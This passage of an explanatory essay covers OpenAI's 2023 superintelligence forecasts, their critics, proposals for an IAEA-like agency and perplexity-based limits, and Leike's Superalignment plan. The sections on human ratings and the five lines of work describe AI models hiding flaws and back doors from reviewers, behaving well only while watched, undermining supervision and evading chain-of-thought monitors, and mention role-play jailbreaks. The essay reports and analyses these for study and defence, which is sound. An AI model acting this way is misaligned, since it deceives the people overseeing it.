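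A smooth curve through the AI Impacts figures for high-level machine intelligence, 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, gives a rough estimate of 25% by 2033. A straight line between Cotra's figures for 2030 and 2036 also gives 25%. Metaculus users put the chance of AGI by then, under their stronger definition, above 50%. If these forecasts were right, OpenAI's word "conceivable" was cautious, especially since the AI Impacts threshold is higher than OpenAI's. The superforecasters would have disagreed, since they gave only about a 5% chance by 2035 to a system that would not have to outperform experts at anything. Researchers asked about whole occupations also gave less than 10% by 2033.

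The July statement had much less support from other forecasters. Nobody in the table was forecasting superintelligence. The closest question was in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, where the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Leike and Sutskever's timeline required that step, and everything before it, to happen within about seven years. Cotra's 15% by 2030 was for transformative AI, which might fall well short of superintelligence, so her figure for the July claim would presumably have been lower. On these numbers, the July statement's "could" was defensible, but only as a warning about an unlikely event.

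### Doubts that language models lead there

Sceptics thought OpenAI was extrapolating from a technology that would stop improving. Before ChatGPT existed, several teams in the tournament had already argued that deep learning, and the transformer design behind the GPT models in particular, might have basic limits that more compute and data could not remove, so AGI would need another breakthrough. They also pointed to about 75 years of AI research in which optimistic predictions had repeatedly failed. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who testified at the same Senate hearing as Altman, did not think superpowerful AI was near, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. The newsletter also questioned whether three months of progress could justify OpenAI's change of tone, since in February Altman had still placed superintelligence in the long term.

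The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that AI researchers were the right people to ask how soon machines would be smarter than people. She suggested asking cognitive scientists, who know something about human intelligence. Hinton replied, "I am a cognitive scientist." But one cognitive scientist's opinion doesn't answer her objection that the people making these forecasts understood AI but not human intelligence.

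The survey contains a better argument against OpenAI's July forecast than most critics made. The researchers surveyed expected AI to be able to write a high-quality machine learning paper in about 19 years, around 2042, and to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in about 22. When asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, they most often named one in computing and mathematics. If the researchers were right about their own work, the acceleration that the July forecast relies on would come more than ten years too late.

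Their record gives some reason to listen to them. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey against what had happened since and found that the 352 experts had done astonishingly well. Only one milestone, an AI that beats people at the video game Angry Birds, had fallen outside their 90% range. The essay was much more critical of the 2022 survey. Researchers may also overestimate the difficulty of their own job.

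The best reply to the sceptics is the record of forecasts like theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions with outcomes for the 38 tournament questions whose outcomes were known. On the four questions about AI results, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters, who expected AGI later than the experts did, were therefore more surprised by AI results in the three years after they made their forecasts.

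Four results are a small sample, and all of them come from tests with clear answers. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The dispute over GPT-4's bar exam score applies here too, because a gold medal in mathematics doesn't show that a system can do a mathematician's job. But the sceptics of 2022 expected slower progress even on tests, and they were wrong about that.

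The sceptics' claim that AGI needs another breakthrough is harder to check, but it weakens OpenAI's forecast less than it seems to. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and GPT-4 came out six years later. To reject OpenAI's claim that superintelligence by 2033 was "conceivable", a sceptic would need to be confident that no comparable idea would arrive and mature by then, and few sceptics argued for that. The objection is much stronger against the July statement, because a breakthrough would have had to come almost at once.

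### The charges of hype and self-interest

Other critics were less concerned with whether the date was right than with why OpenAI had published the forecast. A company that sells AI gains if customers, investors and potential employees believe that its next products will be superhuman. The Algorithmic Bridge argued that the possibility of superintelligence might be the only reason to set up a new regulator, "which OpenAI could influence", because existing agencies could deal with the problems of existing AI.

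OpenAI's response to EU regulation gave this suspicion some support. In June 2023 TIME reported, citing documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to soften the EU's AI Act. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves, a label that would have brought much stricter duties. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft did not apply the label to them, but it placed some separate duties on their makers. Altman also told reporters in London, two days after the May post, that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He took this back within days.

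The May post counts against the simplest version of the charge, that OpenAI wanted rules to crush smaller rivals. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power* reported that the founders wanted to let companies and open-source projects develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The heaviest burdens would then fall on OpenAI and its few direct competitors.

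But the exemption also suited OpenAI. In the same post, the founders compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies, so they evidently did not intend the strict regime to cover ChatGPT. As it had in Brussels, the company favoured light rules for the products it was selling, and in May it added strict ones for systems that nobody had built. Someone who sincerely thought GPT-4 fairly harmless and superintelligence very dangerous would recommend this policy, but so would a company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much in the short term.

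There is decent evidence that the forecast was sincere. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman published a two-part essay arguing that people should fear machine superintelligence and regulate it. The Algorithmic Bridge, which criticized the May post, concluded from this that he "says what he believes" and that his fault was overconfidence. Outside forecasts also made a ten-year warning look reasonable. Cotra and the Metaculus users had no OpenAI product to sell, and Hinton had just left Google. A date invented for publicity would not usually be so close to their estimates.

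The timing is the best evidence that self-interest played a part. If Altman had believed this since 2015, OpenAI could have warned about superintelligence on its blog at any point in the next seven years. It started when it had a hit product and legislators were deciding how to regulate it. An innocent explanation is that GPT-4 made the subject look pressing to everyone, as the Metaculus medians show. The Algorithmic Bridge's verdict of sincerity seems about right, but OpenAI could have been both sincere and self-interested. People easily believe things that are good for their company, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much this affected the choice of "ten years" or "this decade". The motive has no bearing on whether the date is right.

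### The argument that OpenAI should stop

Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur, took the July announcement at face value. In The Information, a technology news site, he wrote that month that the new team's job was to stop computers that match or beat people at any task from wreaking havoc. He concluded that OpenAI should pause.

OpenAI had supplied the premises for this conclusion when Leike and Sutskever gave their date, warned of human extinction and admitted that they might fail. The argument also works with fairly low probabilities. A 20% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and a 50% chance that nobody can control it by then would mean a 10% chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence, and a developer that accepts these numbers needs a very good reason to keep going. A sceptic who puts the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 1% ends up with 0.5%, which is why the date matters so much to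 this debate.

Others shared Shapira's view. After GPT-4 came out, an open letter had called for a six-month halt to developing more powerful systems, and OpenAI had rejected the idea. Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* in May that it might be "quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further", but that it was "completely naive" to think this would happen.

OpenAI's main technical objection to a pause was the overhang argument, a version of which Brockman had made in a TED talk in April. According to this argument, chips, algorithms and data would keep improving during a pause, so when developers resumed, they could combine these gains at once, and AI would improve suddenly instead of in steps that society could adapt to. The Algorithmic Bridge accepted this argument but pointed out that it also counts against OpenAI's proposal in May to limit how fast the most advanced AI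 improves each year. The founders apparently thought a slowdown was acceptable if the leading developers agreed on it, so overhang cannot have been their only objection.

The argument also assumes that chip production would continue unchanged during a pause. Advanced chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, so governments could restrict them, and much less hardware would then pile up. But that would take an international agreement, which a single company can't bring about by pausing.

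The stronger reply is that if OpenAI alone had stopped in July 2023, Google, Anthropic and others could have continued, and the new team would have been left with models that Leike had found too weak to help with alignment research. But OpenAI had the strongest model on the market and its rivals were trying to catch up, so a halt might have slowed everyone down. Someone who accepts OpenAI's timeline could therefore support or oppose a halt at one company, depending on whether they think it would delay superintelligence or only change who builds it.

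## What did OpenAI ask governments to do about superintelligence, and what came of it?

Shapira took OpenAI's date as a reason to stop, whereas the founders had used their May 2023 forecast to argue for building institutions. They argued that because AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years, and superintelligence might threaten human existence, "we can't just be reactive", so governments and companies had to prepare before such systems existed.

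The argument works even at a fairly low probability, because international institutions take so long to build. The founders' model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. It dates from 1957 (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*), twelve years after the first atomic bombs. The treaty that commits most countries to accept its inspections took effect in 1970. At the same pace, an effort begun in May 2023 would produce an agency in 2035 and binding inspections in 2048, both after the founders' ten-year forecast period.

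### The proposals of May 2023

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever first asked the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up one project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much the capability of the most advanced AI grows each year. A joint project would end the race by merging the competitors. A growth limit would leave the companies independent, but it would require a unit for measuring capability, and the founders did not suggest one.

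Their second proposal was "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, an international authority over any effort above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and set rules for how widely they could deploy a system and how they had to secure it. Companies would first adopt some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. The founders wanted the authority to deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

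The third item was the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which OpenAI called an open research question. The company could work on this without anyone else's agreement, and it announced its Superalignment team six weeks later.

Two days after the post appeared, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online education, called it "a bid to entrench the major players" because new entrants would have to submit to the authority. The exemption for models below the threshold weakens this charge and the similar one about crushing smaller rivals. Downes also asked why anyone would entrust the job to major governments or to the companies that had built the technology. The founders wanted people around the world to decide the limits democratically, but admitted that they did not yet know how to organise this.

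OpenAI also opposed trying to stop superintelligence altogether, writing that this would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might not work. But the inspectorate it proposed would need a good deal of surveillance too, because it would have to find every training run above the threshold, including any that a developer or a government wanted to hide. A ban would need more, because it has to hold against everyone for as long as it lasts, while developers who are allowed to continue under supervision have less reason to cheat.

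### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare these accounts with the physical stock. They weigh and sample uranium and plutonium, seal containers, leave cameras in plants, and check that what went into a facility matches what came out. They aim to detect in time the loss of enough material for a bomb, which the agency takes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared one, and the agency drew up an additional agreement that gives them wider access. Inspectors cannot shut anything down, but the agency reports violations to its board, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council.

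The analogy holds best for hardware. Training one of the largest models takes about as much electricity as a town uses and a data centre full of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Like enriched uranium, these resources are scarce, expensive and hard to hide. The founders thought that tracking compute and energy "could go a long way", which seems right for finding large training runs.

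Nuclear-style accounting doesn't work for trained models, because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Diverting plutonium leaves the stock short by that amount, but stealing a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors could monitor a data centre perfectly and still miss a stolen copy held elsewhere.

A compute threshold also restricts less as algorithms improve, a problem with no close parallel in bomb physics. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms add half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year. At that rate, after four years, a developer who stayed just below a fixed threshold could train a model that would have needed 100 times as much compute when the regulator set it.

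The worst gap is that no one can say how much capability makes an AI system dangerous, or what unit to measure it in, whereas physicists know that a bomb needs roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium.

OpenAI's proposal would also need the strongest countries to accept more oversight than they ever accepted for nuclear energy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections of countries that gave up nuclear weapons, while the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers accept them only by choice. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are among those five. The proposed authority would also have more power than the IAEA, which cannot restrict what a country deploys.

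### What exists in December 2026

Three and a half years later there is no such inspectorate. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Sutskever signed it, as did John Schulman, one of the six people the founders had thanked in May 2023. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* went further than the statement, describing it as a call to help slow the release of the most advanced models.

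OpenAI had renewed its request a few weeks earlier. On 3 June it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), asking for a US federal framework and a stronger CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing. On 8 June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Days earlier, Anthropic had called for an option to pause. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* noted that both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public. The Decoder found OpenAI's request awkward beside the goals in the same post, which include building an automated AI researcher.

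Altman had not signed the employees' statement, but on 28 July, the day they published it, he said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. He wanted a method that would not feel like regulatory capture or "collusion among the frontier labs". Collusion is a practical worry because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law. A government can remove that risk by ordering or approving the slowdown, which is one reason companies that say they want to slow down keep appealing to the US government.

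In September the company made more specific requests. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on capability, and for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. He kept the 2023 exemption, limiting the rules to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. He also endorsed four California bills and said that OpenAI had changed its mind about some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. This is a real change for a company that had lobbied in Brussels to keep GPT-3 out of the high-risk category.

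Governments have so far offered mostly voluntary arrangements. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord resembles the first step in the founders' plan, in which companies voluntarily adopt some of the rules. After Trump met Xi Jinping that month, Washington also announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. Any inspectorate would probably require talks between the two leading countries first, and is still a long way off.

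The most forceful intervention came from the United States acting alone. The Straits Times reported that earlier in 2026 the US government had cited national security to block the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies complied voluntarily until the government reversed the orders. Restricting deployment was one of the powers the founders wanted an international authority to have.

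### The essay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and Brockman, who had written the May 2023 post with a third author. According to TechCrunch, as cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the essay appeared a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented legislative proposals on the pace of AI development.

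They proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits can rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

| | May 2023 | November 2026 |
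|---|---|---|
| Date | "Conceivable" within ten years | None |
| What to limit | Yearly growth in capability at the frontier | How far superintelligence exceeds people |
| Trigger for extra rules | A threshold of capability or compute | Successive capability thresholds, based on perplexity and other tests |
| Who enforces | An international authority with powers to inspect, audit and restrict | Not stated |
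| Competition | Possibly one project under major governments | Many competing companies with common standards |
| Technical aim | Make superintelligence safe | Keep AI systems possible to monitor; even perfect alignment may not be enough |
| Smaller developers | Exempt below the threshold | Not mentioned |
| Who decides | People around the world, democratically | "Society" |
| Not building it | Stopping is risky and may be impossible | Better never to build it than to lose control |

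The later text goes further in what it would limit. In 2023 the founders wrote as if developers could make a superintelligence as capable as they liked once they had solved the technical problem of making it safe. Altman and Brockman now write that people may be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding, even if its makers have aligned it perfectly. On that view, complete success by the Superalignment team would not have been enough to ensure human control.

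The essay is much weaker on enforcement. It drops the inspectorate and does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called it "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced. Given the requests of June and September, the essay may just leave enforcement to other documents, but a rival could not tell from the essay what it would be agreeing to.

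Altman and Brockman gave one reason for the proposal that they had not given in 2023. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs were applying similar standards. Shared rules would spread that burden. The argument is self-interested but sound, because a company that expects its rivals to carry on has less reason to stop.

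### Perplexity as a threshold

The essay takes its measure from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. It is the exponential of the test loss L, which Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020:

perplexity = exp(L)

Log-perplexity and loss are therefore the same quantity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI reported log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

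| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

(The probabilities in the third column assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.) Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities mainly come from progress on this number. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported his warning that AI could produce a rapid series of advances in training "as soon as 2027", faster than monitoring would improve. He therefore wanted developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. His example was developing a successor to chain-of-thought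 monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current monitors of this kind to become less reliable as models improve.

Perplexity has an advantage over the 2023 compute threshold because more efficient algorithms lower a model's perplexity, while a compute limit misses them. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, made this point in a personal capacity, writing as Tenobrus. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also welcomed the publication.

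Its biggest weakness is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki acknowledged that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same in OpenAI's own figures, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

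Comparing companies is also difficult, because each splits text into tokens in its own way. If two models both give the correct next word a probability of 25%, they predict it equally well. But if the first treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity is 1.39, while if the second splits it into two tokens and gives each 50%, its log-perplexity is 0.69, which looks far better. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the adjustment, because dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes gives both models in the example the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested a measure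 of this kind.

Checking the scores is harder, because a test text is useful only if no model has trained on it. OpenAI therefore cannot publish its sample, and outsiders cannot reproduce its figures. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it had access to OpenAI's test set and used the same tokens. A company could also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thought a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game. A neutral tester with a secret sample and access to every developer's models, roughly the inspectorate OpenAI proposed in 2023, would deal with much of this.

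Even from a correct score, a regulator could not tell what a model can do. Perplexity depends on how well-judged a model's confidence is as well as on whether it is right, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that it does not always favour the more accurate of two models. For example, a model that gives the correct token a 90% probability nine times out of ten, and one chance in 100,000 the tenth time, has a log-perplexity of 1.25. A model that always gives the correct token 45% and a wrong one 55% has a log-perplexity of 0.80, which is better because lower is better, although its first guess is always wrong. Such extremes should mostly average out over a very large sample of real text, so this matters less for comparing successive models from one company than for the claim that the score measures intelligence.

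The more serious problem is choosing the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the next window will bring. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, which Mint's *Explained* lists among the weaknesses he conceded. He expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that score. If he is right, a yearly limit of, say, 0.02 would allow a bigger jump in ability every year. The scale also has no human score, so it cannot show how far a system exceeds people, which is what the November essay aims to limit.

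Stein-Perlman objected to the whole approach, arguing that better algorithms would pile up while the limit lasted, a version of the overhang argument. He preferred a cap on compute, but that only partly avoids the problem, because research needs fewer chips than training and would continue under the cap too.

Pachocki had not named a score at which developers should stop. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), in International Business Times Australia, cites a Reuters report that his proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The essay of 30 November did not supply these details. Anthropic, which prefers tests of capability, had not published comparable figures when Mowshowitz wrote. He thought securities law might prevent it from doing so until 14 December, when the quiet period after its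 stock market listing ends.

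## Why four years, and what was the plan?

Limits on AI development, whether an agency enforces them or companies agree on them, only give people more time to work out how to control a superintelligence. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to do that. The four years were not Leike's date for AGI, which a listener had asked about through 80,000 Hours. Leike called them "a middle ground". He did not know how much time there would be, and he wanted a solution well before anyone needed it and an ambitious deadline that the team might still meet. On AXRP he added that the solution had to come early enough to be useful even if AI improved very fast.

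The four-year deadline is consistent with the July forecast but doesn't follow from it. Success in July 2027 would have left two and a half years until the end of 2029, and a goal of three or five years would also have fit. So nobody can infer from the deadline when Leike and Sutskever expected superintelligence.

Leike used "core technical challenges" to mean finding a general method for aligning one AI system with one set of human values, when the system is vastly smarter than people, works faster and runs as many cooperating copies. He left out whose values those should be, how to stop people from misusing an obedient system, and what happens if every company has an aligned AI that pursues the company's profits. He thought the world also had to solve these problems, but they were not his team's job.

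### The schedule

On AXRP, Leike worked backwards from mid-2027. By mid-2026, if models were capable enough, the team wanted to have mostly finished its automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a human researcher. By mid-2025, the team wanted to know which techniques could make such a system trustworthy, and to have broken the problem down enough that most of the remaining work was engineering.

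People would therefore have had about two years for research and one for building. The automated researcher would then have had the final year to work out how to align a superintelligence, which Leike said nobody knew how to do. Giving the hardest part a single year only makes sense if the automated researcher works far faster than people. OpenAI dissolved the team more than a year before the first two years were due to end.

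Leike had an answer for each way the schedule could go wrong, though his answers were less specific for the worse cases. If models lagged, the project would take longer "for the best reasons", because the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence seemed likely to come sooner, the team would have to adapt its plan. If capable models arrived on time but the alignment methods were not ready, OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal, then find more time or change its approach.

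Leike described this last case in more detail to 80,000 Hours. The team would show outsiders everything it had tried and argue that all the leading labs should put more resources into alignment and slow down. OpenAI's nonprofit board could refuse to release a model, but for the rest of the world Leike, like the founders, wanted something like an IAEA for AI, which still doesn't exist.

Leike most wanted to avoid a situation in which a company has a system that is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried and releasing it would earn, say, a billion dollars a week. The company waits a week, the experts' tests are inconclusive, and they ask for another week. Leike thought that nobody would release a system everyone knew to be misaligned, so he believed much of the danger came from not knowing whether a system was aligned. He therefore worried more about measuring how aligned a system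 is than about making it more aligned.

### Why human ratings would stop working

Leike expected that once people could no longer judge a model's answers reliably, RLHF would teach the model which kinds of mistakes they miss, a worse problem than a weak training signal. Human ratings discourage only the mistakes that raters notice. If a program has ten bugs and its reviewer can find six, training discourages only those six. After many rounds, a deceptive model could use what it learned to hide a back door where reviewers would miss it.

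Ratings also go wrong when the model and the rater have different information. If a rater believes something false, training rewards the model for repeating it. If the model has information that the rater lacks, training can teach the model to leave it out. Leike thought there were probably few subjects on which the two have exactly the same amount of information, and he was surprised that RLHF works as well as it does.

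Hiring better raters would help for a while, but people's abilities don't improve along with the models'. A deeper problem is that rating observed behaviour can't distinguish a system that wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are watching, because both behave the same under observation. In a footnote to the July post, OpenAI listed two more assumptions that might fail. Models might not carry their good behaviour over from training to use, and they might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

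### Five lines of work

Leike told 80,000 Hours that he expected the industry to produce models that could do machine learning research whether or not OpenAI took part. The team had to make such a model trustworthy enough for people to rely on its alignment research, because a model with other aims could recommend techniques that gave it, or its successors, more power. Leike said that some readers of the July post had mistakenly thought OpenAI wanted the team to build a brilliant AI researcher.

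He divided the researcher's work into two kinds. Writing code, running experiments and reading results are much the same in alignment as in the rest of machine learning, and he expected others to automate them. Deciding which experiments are worth running, and what to do after finishing a paper, is harder to automate in alignment, where experts disagree about the basics. The team would concentrate on this second kind. People would hand tasks over to the AI one type at a time and spend their own time on whatever it still did badly.

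The team planned to train the model with some methods and check it with others, because a model can learn to pass any test used in its training.

*Scalable oversight* was the main training method. In its simplest version, a second model critiques the first model's work for a human reviewer. Confirming one suspected bug is much easier than searching a whole program, and a wrong critique does little harm because the reviewer can ignore it. With this assistant, a person can supervise training on a harder task, which can produce a better assistant, and so on. In other versions, two AI systems debate a question before a human judge, or people split a task into parts small enough to evaluate. Leike had favourites but wanted to try them all and measure which worked best.

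Measuring this is difficult because alignment research has no set of known correct answers to check against. Leike's solution was to have a researcher or a model insert a subtle flaw into a piece of work, then show a person either the original or the flawed version, chosen at random. The test compares how often people find the flaw with and without AI assistance. In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, assisted reviewers found 50% more flaws in summaries.

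The same damaged samples can also show whether a model fails to report flaws it can detect. Researchers train one copy of the model to tell damaged work from sound work and ask another copy to criticise the same work. If the first copy recognises 90% of the flaws and the second mentions only 60%, the second is leaving out many flaws that the model can detect. Leike called the difference the discriminator-critique gap. He argued that training the first copy should bring out the knowledge if the model has it. By his rough calculation, if a single neuron registered that code was bad, the number of examples needed to find it would be about the logarithm of the number of neurons. GPT-2 has about 300,000, so 18 or 19 examples would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. He acknowledged that real models spread their knowledge over many neurons, so the true number would be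 higher.

A small gap is reassuring only about flaws the model can recognise. If neither copy notices a mistake, the gap is zero even though the mistake is still there.

*Generalization* concerns work that no person looks at. Leike had originally planned to avoid depending on it by having people check a random sample of the model's work, so that the unchecked cases resembled the checked ones. Sutskever kept asking whether researchers could do better by understanding how models extend what they learn. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT, almost entirely on English instructions, but it also followed instructions in German, though it sometimes replied in English. ChatGPT's training to refuse certain requests, however, often failed when a user asked it to play a role. Leike said he didn't know why following instructions carried over to new situations and refusing requests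 didn't. If researchers could control this, they could train a model to be truthful on questions that people can answer with certainty and then ask it whether a complicated program hides a flaw. The team's first paper, in December 2023, was about this problem.

*Robustness* work would automate the search for bad behaviour, such as prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. *Automated interpretability* would automate the search for problems in a model's internals. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network and change any value in it, but there are far too many neurons to study one by one. OpenAI had therefore used GPT-4 to write explanations of all the neurons in GPT-2, though most of them were poor. Leike thought that interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, but he valued it as an independent check. He warned that training a model until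 the tools found nothing would probably make the tools useless.

*Adversarial testing* would check all the other methods. The team would train a deceptive model with a harmless secret goal, such as running a do-nothing Python command whenever it thinks nobody is looking. If the other methods failed to detect it, they might also fail to detect a dangerous one. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into your office and shake your hand. He did not want to train a model to copy itself out of OpenAI's computers, because it might succeed.

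### How each system would help align the next

Leike told 80,000 Hours that people alive today might not be able to figure out how to align a system vastly smarter than humans. He argued that they only need to align one about as smart as the best alignment researchers, which he called a "minimal viable product" for alignment.

If human researchers could work out how to align the next model, GPT-N+1, then GPT-N, a system as smart as they are, could do it too. Once aligned, GPT-N+1 could work on GPT-N+2, and so on up to superintelligence. People would read and publish the results at each stage, and automated tools would monitor the AI systems doing the research. Leike expected the last stages to look very different from the first. He hoped that by then there might be learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees, because tests alone would not give enough confidence in a superintelligence.

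The argument works like a proof by induction, so it can fail at the start or at any later step. GPT-N may only appear to be aligned, or the next model may be so much harder to align that the current one can't do it. Leike set the condition that researchers must be confident in each new system before they use it for alignment research, but small risks add up over many steps. If each step has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only 60%. Raising that to 85% would require a chance of more than 98% at each step. The steps would not be independent, though. A method that works once will often work again, and a later system might catch an earlier mistake or inherit it.

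Leike told the podcast AXRP that he saw an 85% chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, mentioned a play-money prediction market that stood at 15%. Leike pointed out that the market was on success within four years, which is harder.

RLHF was one reason for his optimism. When he began working on it, he thought he and his colleagues probably couldn't make it work well in the time they had, but it worked much better than he had hoped. He argued that since a failure would have made him more pessimistic, the success should make him more optimistic. That is fair, but the success should count for less than he suggests. RLHF succeeded on tasks that people could judge, and the plan exists because he expects AI to take on tasks that people can't.

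### The automation arithmetic

The final year of the schedule depends on Leike's multiples of 100 and 1,000. They assume that AI takes no time over its share f of the work, so that people's output rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f)

On a 1,000-hour project, raising the automated share of the work from 99% to 99.9% saves people only nine more hours but multiplies their output per hour by ten. Nearly all the gain comes from automating the last few percent, provided the automated work takes none of their time. If they have to check it, the gain is much smaller.

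| Share of work automated | Output if AI work costs people no time | Output if checking takes 1% as long as doing the work | Output if checking takes 5% as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 9 times | 7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 50 times | 17 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 91 times | 20 times |

If checking makes up 5% of the work and doesn't get faster, output can rise at most 20-fold, however much of the rest AI does. Scalable oversight therefore has to make checking extremely fast as well as reliable, or the final year of the schedule is much too short.

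The formula also requires that the remaining human tasks don't become slower or harder, that there is enough compute for all the extra experiments, and that nobody has to wait for results. A hundred times as many projects won't produce a hundred times as much progress if each builds on the one before.

Leike's claims about scale were at the top of this range. The team had about 20 people in mid-2023, and he thought it unlikely to exceed 100. Even 100 people with 1,000 times their normal output would do about 1,900 researcher-years of work a week, roughly the minimum needed to match his remark that automated researchers could do "thousands of years" of work every week. He also spoke of millions of virtual employees, which would mean 10,000 or more for each member of a 100-person team. When the host at 80,000 Hours asked whether people would lose touch with what so many were doing, Leike agreed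 that this was the problem his team had to solve. *Jan Leike*, an index of the blog Astral Codex Ten's writing about him, lists a later post in which he still hopes to put thousands of researcher-years into the problem within a few months.

### Objections and Leike's replies

The approach predated the four-year deadline, which was new in July 2023. Leike had answered common objections to the approach in December 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and both podcast hosts later pressed him on the same objections.

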